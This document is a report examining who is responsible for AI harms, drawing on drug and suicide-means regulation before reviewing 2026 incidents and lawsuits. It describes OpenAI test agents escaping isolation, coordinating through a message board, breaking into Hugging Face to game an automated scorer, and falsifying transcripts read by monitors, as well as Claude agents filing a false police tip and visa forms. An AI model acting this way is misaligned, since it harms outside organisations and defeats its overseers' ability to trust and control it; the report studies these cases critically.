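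The most serious rival explanation is Florida's closure of many clinics that sold opioids freely to visitors from other states. When Alpert and colleagues dropped Florida from the analysis, their estimate rose slightly. Evans and colleagues point out that most of the crackdown came in the second half of 2011, too late to have started the rise. They found some sign that it added to heroin deaths in the states whose residents had used the clinics, but that it accounted for no more than a quarter of the increase there. Some medical researchers also object that heroin use was already growing before 2010, but that slow growth doesn't explain the sudden break.

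The new pill's share of the national increase is harder to estimate. Alpert and colleagues' model predicts that heroin deaths in a state with no earlier OxyContin misuse would have risen by 21% between 2010 and 2013. The actual national rise was 101%, so they attribute up to 80% of the growth to the reformulation. No real state had zero misuse, so this figure depends on the pattern holding beyond the range of the data.

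Neither team found a fall in total deaths. Evans and colleagues write that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented, but their test shows only that they couldn't rule out one-for-one replacement. Both teams' estimates for total deaths are imprecise.

Differences between states are more informative. Evans and colleagues sorted states by how much oxycodone they had received and by their earlier heroin death rate, a rough measure of how easy heroin was to find. Where both were high, combined deaths from opioids and heroin did not fall, and may have risen slightly. Where people used a lot of oxycodone but heroin was scarce, combined deaths grew more slowly after the change. The change thus seems to have saved lives where heroin was scarce, but not where it was easy to find.

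Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, used data up to 2017 and found that the new pill increased overdose deaths in the long run. States with more OxyContin misuse before the reformulation had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl, a much stronger opioid that dealers began mixing into heroin around 2013, and later in deaths involving cocaine. First-time admissions for opioid treatment didn't fall, as they might have if fewer people had started misusing opioids. Powell and Pacula estimate that by 2017 the reformulation had added 11.6 overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people, roughly doubling the rate. In their account, the new pill moved people from a legal market with known doses to an illegal one without quality control, and dealers met the larger demand with deadlier drugs.

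This estimate deserves less confidence than the earlier ones. It again relies on an imaginary country with no earlier misuse, as Powell and Pacula acknowledge, and over seven years states' outcomes can diverge for more reasons. Fentanyl also spread first in the east, where dealers sold white powder heroin that mixed easily with it, so geography may explain some of the pattern. The evidence for a shift to heroin in the first three years is much stronger than the evidence on the final death toll.

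### Household gas and paracetamol

People who lose access to one method don't always switch to another, even when they have a strong reason to look for one. In the early 1960s, British household gas was made mostly from coal and contained carbon monoxide, and gas accounted for about 40% of suicides in England and Wales. The gas industry then changed to other sources, mainly to save money, and the carbon monoxide disappeared. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that suicides by gas fell in every age group and both sexes as the carbon monoxide was removed.

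Total suicides in England and Wales also fell, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide was increasing in most of Europe (Clark and Mayhew, 1988, *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*). If the gas deaths had vanished and nothing else had changed, the 1975 total would have been about 3,430. The actual total was about 260 higher, and population growth could account for much of the difference. Clark and Mayhew concluded that removing an opportunity can prevent even deeply motivated acts, and argued that the same holds for crime.

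Other researchers found some substitution. Kreitman reported that suicide by other means generally rose, markedly so in some groups. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, in *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, found that overdose deaths offset part of the gain among women and younger men. Results from other countries make the picture less clear. The figures below come from rates collected in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021), a review of 62 studies.

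| Place and period | Gas as share of suicides at the start | Change in gas suicide rate | Change in total suicide rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 43% | −83% | −33% |
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | 46% | −95% | −10% |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | 21% | −97% | +31% |
| Switzerland, 1954 to 1965 | 16% | −52% | −18% |
| Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | 4% | −87% | +34% |

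Belgium provides almost no evidence about substitution, because gas accounted for so few suicides there. In the Netherlands the rate of suicide by other means rose by 34 per million while the gas rate fell by under 14, so even complete substitution would explain less than half of the rise. Scotland is harder to explain, because gas had been as important there as in England, yet increases in other suicides offset about three-quarters of the fall in gas suicides. Clark and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, attributed the increases to a coincidental rise in suicide in both Scotland and the Netherlands but conceded that they could not rule out displacement.

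Across all 62 studies, Lim and colleagues found no equivalent shift to other methods when access to a poison fell, and they attributed the changes in other methods to historical trends. They noted that many attempts are impulsive and that people often give up when their intended method isn't available. How governments restrict access also matters. In 1972, Britain began requiring an occupational licence to buy one pesticide, but suicides with it rose from between 5 and 10 in 1971 to 30 in 1977. South Korea banned the same product outright, and within two years pesticide suicides had halved and total suicides had fallen by 13%.

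In September 1998 Britain tried a much milder measure, limiting how much paracetamol, a common painkiller, shops and pharmacies could sell in one pack. A pack limit can't stop a determined person, but it leaves less of the drug at hand during a crisis. Keith Hawton and colleagues, writing in the BMJ in 2013, estimated that paracetamol deaths in England and Wales were 43% lower over the next 11 years than the earlier trend predicted, or about 765 fewer deaths. The raw counts fell further, from 149 in 1997 to 69 in 2009, because the 43% is an average over the whole period, relative to a projection. Lim and colleagues calculate that the suicide rate by all other methods hardly changed, at 0.98 times the earlier rate.

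The pack limit may not be the only cause of the fall in paracetamol deaths. Oliver Morgan and colleagues reported in PLoS Medicine in 2007 that deaths from other kinds of poisoning were falling at about the same time. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an overview of 20 reviews, concludes that pack limits reduced hospital admissions for self-poisoning but had mixed effects on deaths. It rates the one review devoted to paracetamol as critically low in quality. The evidence for gas is stronger, because the change was larger and the fall in total suicides is hard to explain any other way.

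### Making a drug company control its customers

For some medicines, US law requires the manufacturer to keep some control after the sale. Since 2007 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to demand a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) if it thinks a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. In the strictest kind, doctors and pharmacies must enrol, doctors must complete training, and patients may have to sign a form or have regular blood tests.

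The FDA puts the legal duty to reduce and monitor the risk on the company, not on doctors. The company passes some of this work on through conditions of use. It may supply only enrolled pharmacies, which may fill prescriptions only from enrolled doctors. A doctor who refuses to enrol breaks no law but can't get the drug for patients. The company must also report to the FDA on whether the programme is working, and can be fined $250,000 or more if it breaks the rules.

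Fast-acting fentanyl medicines show how such a programme can fail. They relieve sudden bursts of cancer pain, and the FDA approved them only for patients who already take strong opioids around the clock. A normal dose can stop anyone else's breathing. From March 2012 the manufacturers ran a joint REMS meant to keep the drugs away from people who weren't used to opioids. Doctors and pharmacists had to pass a test on who could safely take them. Before each sale to an outpatient, a database checked that the doctor, the pharmacy and the patient had enrolled, but not whether the patient was used to opioids.

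Jeffrey Rollman and colleagues obtained nearly 5,000 pages of FDA documents about the programme through a freedom of information request and published their analysis in JAMA in 2019. The training had evidently taught doctors which patients could take the drugs, but it had not made them follow the rule. Most doctors and pharmacists in the companies' surveys knew the rule, yet insurance records suggested that between about 35% and 55% of the patients who received the drugs were not used to opioids. These records miss medicines bought with cash, so some of these patients may have been used to opioids after all, but even the lower figure is far too high for a programme whose main purpose was to exclude patients who were not.

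The companies had reported these problems to the FDA for years. Rollman and colleagues found that the agency raised concerns but made no substantial change to the programme in its first five years. The manufacturers had little reason to press for changes, since they made money from inappropriate prescriptions. One manufacturer, Insys Therapeutics, was paying doctors to prescribe its fentanyl spray, and in 2019 a federal jury convicted its founder of racketeering conspiracy. In December 2020 the FDA required doctors to document a patient's opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and pharmacies to verify it before dispensing. It also ordered a patient registry to track serious harm.

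The problem went beyond fentanyl. In 2013 the inspector general of the US health department reviewed 49 of these programmes and reported that the FDA had found only seven to be meeting all their goals. Nearly half of the companies' assessments left out information the FDA had asked for.

### How far the lessons apply to software

The OxyContin and gas cases had different outcomes partly because they involved different kinds of people. Someone dependent on opioids needs a replacement every day and will keep looking for one, while someone in a suicidal crisis may not look for another method before the crisis passes. AI misusers can also be persistent or impulsive. A fraudster who makes a living from a model will try several others when one refuses, but a teenager who wants a fake nude image of a classmate may drop the idea if the first app refuses. A developer's safeguards probably work better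 against impulsive misuse, and averaging their effect over all users would hide that difference.

Control over the old product matters just as much. Nobody in Britain could buy coal gas after the network had changed over. Purdue was the only legal maker of OxyContin, and Alpert and colleagues note that it could withdraw the old pill everywhere and for good. Pharmacies still had some in stock, but it made up only 7.4% of OxyContin prescriptions in January 2011 and 0.6% by December. A developer can replace a model it hosts even faster, but it can't replace one whose weights it has published, and some criminals already use open-weight models.

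The comparison with heroin is imperfect in one important way, because heroin was deadlier than the pill it replaced, while a freely available model may be less capable than the one that refused. A criminal who has to switch to it may do less damage, even with nobody monitoring. The value of a hosted model's safeguards therefore depends on how much more capable that model is than the best one anyone can download. A company that releases a powerful model's weights weakens other companies' safeguards as well as giving up its own, much as a plentiful supply of heroin undid the benefit of the new pill. An assessment of the released model alone would miss the effect on other companies' safeguards.

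The fentanyl programme is the closest precedent for monitoring. A developer can detect misuse and write reports about it for years while nothing changes, particularly if the customers responsible pay well. It would help to settle in advance what level of misuse triggers which response, and to give the decision to someone who doesn't depend on the sales. The FDA had the independence and legal power to act but still took years, so a deadline would help too.

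AI researchers also lack the data that made these studies possible, because bank fraud reports rarely identify the model used, whereas death certificates usually identify the drug. A developer's own logs don't show what users do after they switch to another model, just as a survey of OxyContin misuse misses people who switch to another drug. Developers could learn more by introducing a new safeguard in some countries before others and asking banks in both groups to compare fraud losses. Fraudsters work across borders and can disguise their location, so the comparison would probably understate both the benefit and any displacement.

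## Observation of deployed AI: misuse, unexpected behaviour and diffuse effects

Few records link a harm to a particular AI model, so most of the evidence on deployed AI comes from security agencies, chat logs, employment statistics and companies' accounts of their own accidents. Its reliability depends a good deal on who keeps the records.

### Cyberattacks with open models and resold access

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attackers were using software designed to test an organisation's defences with its permission. They ran it using cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

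According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. A lower price can by itself increase the number of attacks. Suppose a break-in attempt takes $500 of a skilled person's time, succeeds against one company in 200, and yields $50,000. The average return is $250, so the attacker doesn't bother. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $20, it becomes worth trying against every such company, even though the chance of success hasn't changed. A developer that only compares its model's abilities with those of existing tools would miss this added risk.

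The NCSC gave no counts, and its announcement is hard to reconcile with reports from shortly before. On September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts on November 3 still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise to September. All of these statements could be true if victims reported late, or if criminals switched to AI tools without attacking much more often overall. The NCSC also said these tools are noisy and easy to detect, which probably makes AI's share of attacks look larger than it is.

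According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. A break-in at one shared supplier can produce reports from many of its clients, but reporting effects are unlikely to explain all of an eightfold rise. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, which is a plausible cause of much of the rise. The total doesn't separate those breaches from the rest, so we can't tell from it how much of the rise AI caused.

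Who could have detected these attacks depends on how the attackers got their model. If they bought resold access, the developer's logs contain the attack and it can close the accounts, although a reseller mixes many buyers' requests together and can open new accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has no such logs, so the attacked organisation may be the first to notice anything. The NCSC believes that ordinary good security practice would have stopped nearly everything it has seen, which means the attacked organisation is also best placed to prevent the attack. In Calabresi's terms, that organisation, rather than the customers whose data the attackers steal, is the cheapest cost avoider for most of these attacks.

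### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can attack software. It had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities, and it relied on isolation to keep the agents away from real systems.

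The agents reached the internet through an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and they also used it as a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the three investigators work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the third at Redwood Research. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Their written reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

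OpenAI's technical report shows that its staff had several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using a message board a month later |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
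| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline and tightened access, then resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert revealed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

The break-in at Hugging Face happened between July 11 and 13, after three of these four warnings. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

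The strongest reason for calling this risk beyond OpenAI's control is that the agents found previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. After OpenAI closed one route to the internet, the agents found another within days. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent a repeat. Some Hugging Face users also contributed by leaving their credentials exposed online.

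But OpenAI chose to run the test and which safeguards to switch off, and it could have stopped the run on June 27 with some delay to its work. It could also have waited longer before restarting on July 7. By its own account, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't grasp the significance of the message board at that point. OpenAI may be unable to train a model that never attempts such an attack, but it could still watch the test closely and stop it. The British nuclear regulator's phrase "control or influence" would cover everything from the May warning onwards.

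OpenAI points out that its public products have protections that these agents lacked. In a test it built afterwards, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the incident and found it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These results are reassuring about ChatGPT, but they also mean OpenAI already had a tool that could have raised the alarm. A developer that switches off safeguards for a good reason needs stronger isolation and monitoring to compensate.

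The evidence is unusually good for an AI incident. The outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and Hugging Face published its own account. But OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, which excluded the events in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though they wrote that they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They had far too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents in the incident.

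Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, so that the log showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The falsification was small in scale, but a monitor that reads only such transcripts is relying on a record that the system it observes can alter. Drug regulators do not face this problem when they monitor medicines.

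### Anthropic's late discoveries

Other developers had similar accidents. Martin writes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. Anthropic's case is informative mainly because of how long the company took to find out.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, and that in August, while gathering material for METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January. All four incidents happened during tests built by an outside company. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration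 error had connected the test environment to the open internet. Anthropic depended, as deployers usually do, on someone else's assurance that a component met its conditions of use.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 380 working years, so a developer has little choice but to use one model to check another. The search found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

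In one less severe case, on July 18, a Claude model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder and claimed to have seen someone matching the description. ABC News reported in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) that the model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system treated the tip as spam, and it never reached the murder investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable.

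Claude models also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, says this happened after practice environments failed to load. The models submitted one application in May and nineteen in August, so nobody had acted on the first in time to prevent the others. The department had processed none of them when they came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic says the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact".

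That seems a fair description of the harm, though luck played a part, since the police never explained why their system rejected the tip. The cases are also even harder than OpenAI's to describe as beyond the developer's control, because the agents didn't need to defeat any security to submit a public form. Anthropic could have prevented the police tip with one more line of instructions or, more reliably, by giving the agents copies of websites instead of the real ones.

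The people affected could not monitor the AI themselves. Philadelphia's police could see a tip but not that an AI model had written it. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* also notes that some organisations learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them, months later. The party that caused the harm may hold the record of what happened, and may never look at it unless prompted from outside. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it was preparing files for an outsider, which is a good argument for giving outsiders regular access.

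All the public evidence on the false tip and the visa forms exists because Anthropic was willing to look for it and publish it. A developer that searched less would appear to have a better record. Counts of self-reported incidents therefore can't be used to rank companies by safety, at least until every company has to search to the same standard.

### Harm to users in long conversations

People also use chatbots for company and advice, sometimes for hours a day over many months. US states and families have filed lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged some users' delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, filed one of the earliest suits that August. They allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and, drawing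 on the same chat logs, says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

A single case can't show how often this happens, or whether the person would have come to harm anyway. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively. These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, and many of them would naturally bring those thoughts to a chatbot.

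An experiment can give better evidence about causes. Fang and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so people who were becoming lonelier may have used the chatbot more. A four-week trial with ordinary volunteers is also a poor way to detect a rare crisis that develops over months. If one user in 10,000 suffers serious harm, a trial of 981 people will most likely include no such case.

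*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a persecution fantasy. The researchers found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users tended to rate the more worrying conversations higher than others, so a company that relies on customer satisfaction to detect this harm will probably miss it. The researchers measured the potential for harm and could rarely observe what users did after the chat.

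Only the company that runs a chatbot can follow one person across months of conversations, see whether its systems flagged them, and check what anyone did about it. It can also compare groups of users in ways outsiders can't. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT markedly more flattering and withdrew it within days. If some users received the update before others, OpenAI could check whether signs of delusion rose first in the early group, much as economists compared states with more and less OxyContin misuse. A change that lasted longer would give a better test, because a few days may be too short for such harm to develop. Even then, the logs would show only what people typed. Linking them to hospital records or deaths would require health authorities' help and strict privacy protections.

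Since the developer hosts the conversation, it can also help prevent the harm. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer, a design problem it can work on. Intervening in individual cases is harder. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 1.2 million users at risk in a week and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million by mistake. Showing all 9 million a helpline number does little harm, but calling the police or a parent would do a great deal. If another company has built a companion app on the model, that company also knows things the developer doesn't, such as the user's age, and has to do some of the monitoring.

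### Employment and the problem of attribution

When a company responds to AI by advertising fewer junior jobs, no log or incident report records it, and the people who would have been hired don't know it. Researchers can detect the effect only by comparing large groups of workers. Three studies from 2026 did this and reached different conclusions.

*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that in the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence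 that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs that AI hardly affects.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. A firm with 1,000 staff might normally hire 50 young people a year to replace leavers. If it hires only 40, its youth hiring falls by 20%, but its workforce is just 1% smaller at year end. A study of hiring would detect this quickly, but a study of total employment might not for years. The French findings fit that pattern.

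The Canadian result raises a more serious doubt about whether AI is the cause at all. If youth hiring falls by 15% in exposed jobs and by 12% in the rest, then at most 3 points of the fall are specific to exposed jobs, and something else explains the other 12. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when interest rates were rising sharply and technology companies were ending a pandemic hiring spree. Programmers are highly exposed to AI and unusually likely to work for such companies. In an earlier paper on the same question, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared different occupations inside the same firm, so that a shock to the whole firm would cancel out. This is an improvement, but a firm short of cash may still cut junior programmers before junior salespeople.

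The employment gap between exposed and unexposed jobs can also overstate the loss. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a warehouse job instead, employment is lower in the exposed group and higher in the unexposed one, so the gap widens even though the graduate is working. The American and French results make some effect on young people's entry into exposed jobs likely, but the Canadian result is a good reason not to assume that the effect is large everywhere.

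None of this evidence links the harm to a particular model. Studies of this kind typically score an occupation by how many of its tasks AI could do, which doesn't show whether an employer uses AI, let alone whose. Developers could help by publishing which occupations use their models and for what, but usage logs only cover work done with the model, and the harm here is jobs that employers never advertised. Even a perfect log wouldn't show what an employer would have done without that model. If a developer supplies 30% of the AI that firms use, it hasn't necessarily caused 30% of the missing jobs, because most of its customers could have bought a similar model from a rival.

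That leaves statistical agencies, central banks and payroll processors to monitor the effect, because they hold records on whole populations. Their evidence arrives months or years after employers have made their decisions. No developer could have prevented the effect by changing its own model, and an employer that kept hiring juniors would have borne the cost alone. Governments can respond to the combined effect through training, taxes or support for first-time jobseekers, without first establishing which company's model was responsible.

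## Whom experts, plaintiffs and legislators hold responsible for AI harm

American courts have so far settled little about who is responsible for harm caused by AI. The evidence is mostly opinion: experts' answers to a survey, arguments in unfinished lawsuits and proposed laws.

### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so 163 rated lack of transparency and 34 rated environmental harm.

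The experts rated how responsible seven types of actor are for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of capability (the skills and resources to address the risk), obligation (how far the actor should lead the effort) and causal influence (how far the actor contributes to the harm).

Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received the same on most. People affected by AI who may never use it mostly received 2 or 3. The paper is less clear about users, describing them as at most moderately responsible in one passage but elsewhere grouping them with deployers and infrastructure providers as moderately to highly responsible.

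Some experts' written comments argue for putting less on developers:

- **Jobs.** One expert wrote that a call centre that replaces its staff with a chatbot should look after them, just as nobody expects makers of solar cells to look after coal miners.
- **Privacy.** The deployer decides what data to collect, how long to keep it and what to promise users.
- **Security.** A model can't be expected to secure itself, so whoever runs the system around it has to.
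- **Discrimination.** If knife makers had to answer for stabbings, they would make blunt knives, and attackers would use clubs.

Saeri and colleagues chose the comments partly for their distinct reasoning, so the comments don't show how many experts agreed. The points about jobs and privacy are convincing because the deployer makes the key decisions about both. The knife comparison works better for open-weight models than for hosted ones, since a knife maker can't watch how customers use the knife or take it back.

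Another expert objected to rating regulators highly on fraud. In this view, calling a regulator responsible for fraud is like calling a judge responsible for crime, because the regulator's job is to make somebody else act. The objection shows a weakness in the survey, which used a single rating for different kinds of responsibility. An expert might give a government 5 because it has a duty to protect the public, and a developer 5 because it built the model. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask about the three parts of responsibility separately. They also asked only about addressing risks, which mostly means reducing them, so a high rating for developers does not show that experts think developers should pay for harm.

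The experts rated users and the affected public as the most vulnerable, with medians of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. General-purpose developers were typically rated 3 or 4, mainly because they could face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. It is normal for the most vulnerable people not to be the ones responsible for safety. Airline passengers, for example, don't design aircraft. Regulation and liability give aircraft manufacturers reasons to protect passengers, but Saeri and colleagues consider the equivalents for AI new or missing. They also warn that developers under competitive pressure may lobby for weaker rules, so the two groups the experts rely on most could fail together.

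The panel also estimated how much risk would remain after practical, cost-effective precautions. It put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks at 21% if nothing changed and at 12% with the precautions. For a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment, the chance with the precautions was 11%. These figures depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe, which includes financial losses above $100 billion. One panellist pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would together lose that much if they were out of work for a year, even if society was flourishing.

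A panel like this is better evidence of what specialists expect than of what is true. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and only about 4% of those who named an employer type worked at a frontier AI company. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a good forecasting record do. The last round ended eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the answers may be out of date. More experts or later rounds wouldn't settle who is responsible, because much of the disagreement is about values, as Saeri and colleagues point out.

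### The ChatGPT lawsuits and the misuse defence

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit over Adam Raine's suicide, his parents claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers, and that it was negligent. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Its terms barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred all users from seeking help with self-harm or getting around safeguards. The parents' lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI had designed it to work. The parents also allege that ChatGPT suggested how he could get past its safeguards. At the time of OpenAI's answer, the case was expected to go to a jury.

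Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and if it was the sole cause of the harm. This closely resembles the rule in Guide 51 that a supplier must plan for predictable misuse. OpenAI will struggle to meet California's test because it had built a system to flag messages about self-harm, which suggests it foresaw the danger. A jury can also reduce damages by assigning part of the fault to the user, which is legally easier for OpenAI to argue but means asking jurors to blame a 16-year-old.

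Terms of use are an even weaker defence when the victim never accepted them. The son of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, killed her and then himself. In December 2025 her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her.

These plaintiffs also have to persuade courts that a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over the death of a 14-year-old. The claims could proceed only insofar as they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the decision.

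State attorneys general have relied more on what OpenAI told the public. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight of them sued on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replies that it has built leading protections for young users and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. Deception is generally easier to prove than a chatbot's role in causing a particular death, because a state usually has to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead people and doesn't have to show what one user would have done without the chatbot.

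### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first is unfair competition, which in California covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The second is public nuisance, which lets a state act against unreasonable interference with rights everyone shares, such as the use of a clean river. The state doesn't have to identify each victim.

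The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has obstructed the state's investigation. The California Attorney General argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves against AI companies' unsafe experiments. This argument concerns who should reduce the risk as well as who should pay for it. Attacked organisations may be the cheapest cost avoiders for much ordinary AI-assisted crime, but the state argues that the same reasoning should not apply when a developer's own experiment causes the attack.

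OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint about being singled out is fair, but it is a weak legal defence because a court can find an entire industry's practice careless, as the court did with the tugboats that had no radios.

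Courts have split on nuisance claims against companies. A California appeal court held three companies responsible in 2017 for promoting lead paint for homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. One of its reasons was that a manufacturer doesn't control its product after selling it. That objection has little force here, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

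Boone reports that the state wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's business practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones. The state also seeks civil penalties, which California law caps at $2,500 per unfair business practice. If a court counted only the 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000, but it could count misleading statements to customers instead. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. Penalties go to the government, so they would not compensate Hugging Face or its users.

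### The nonprofits' suit to stop development

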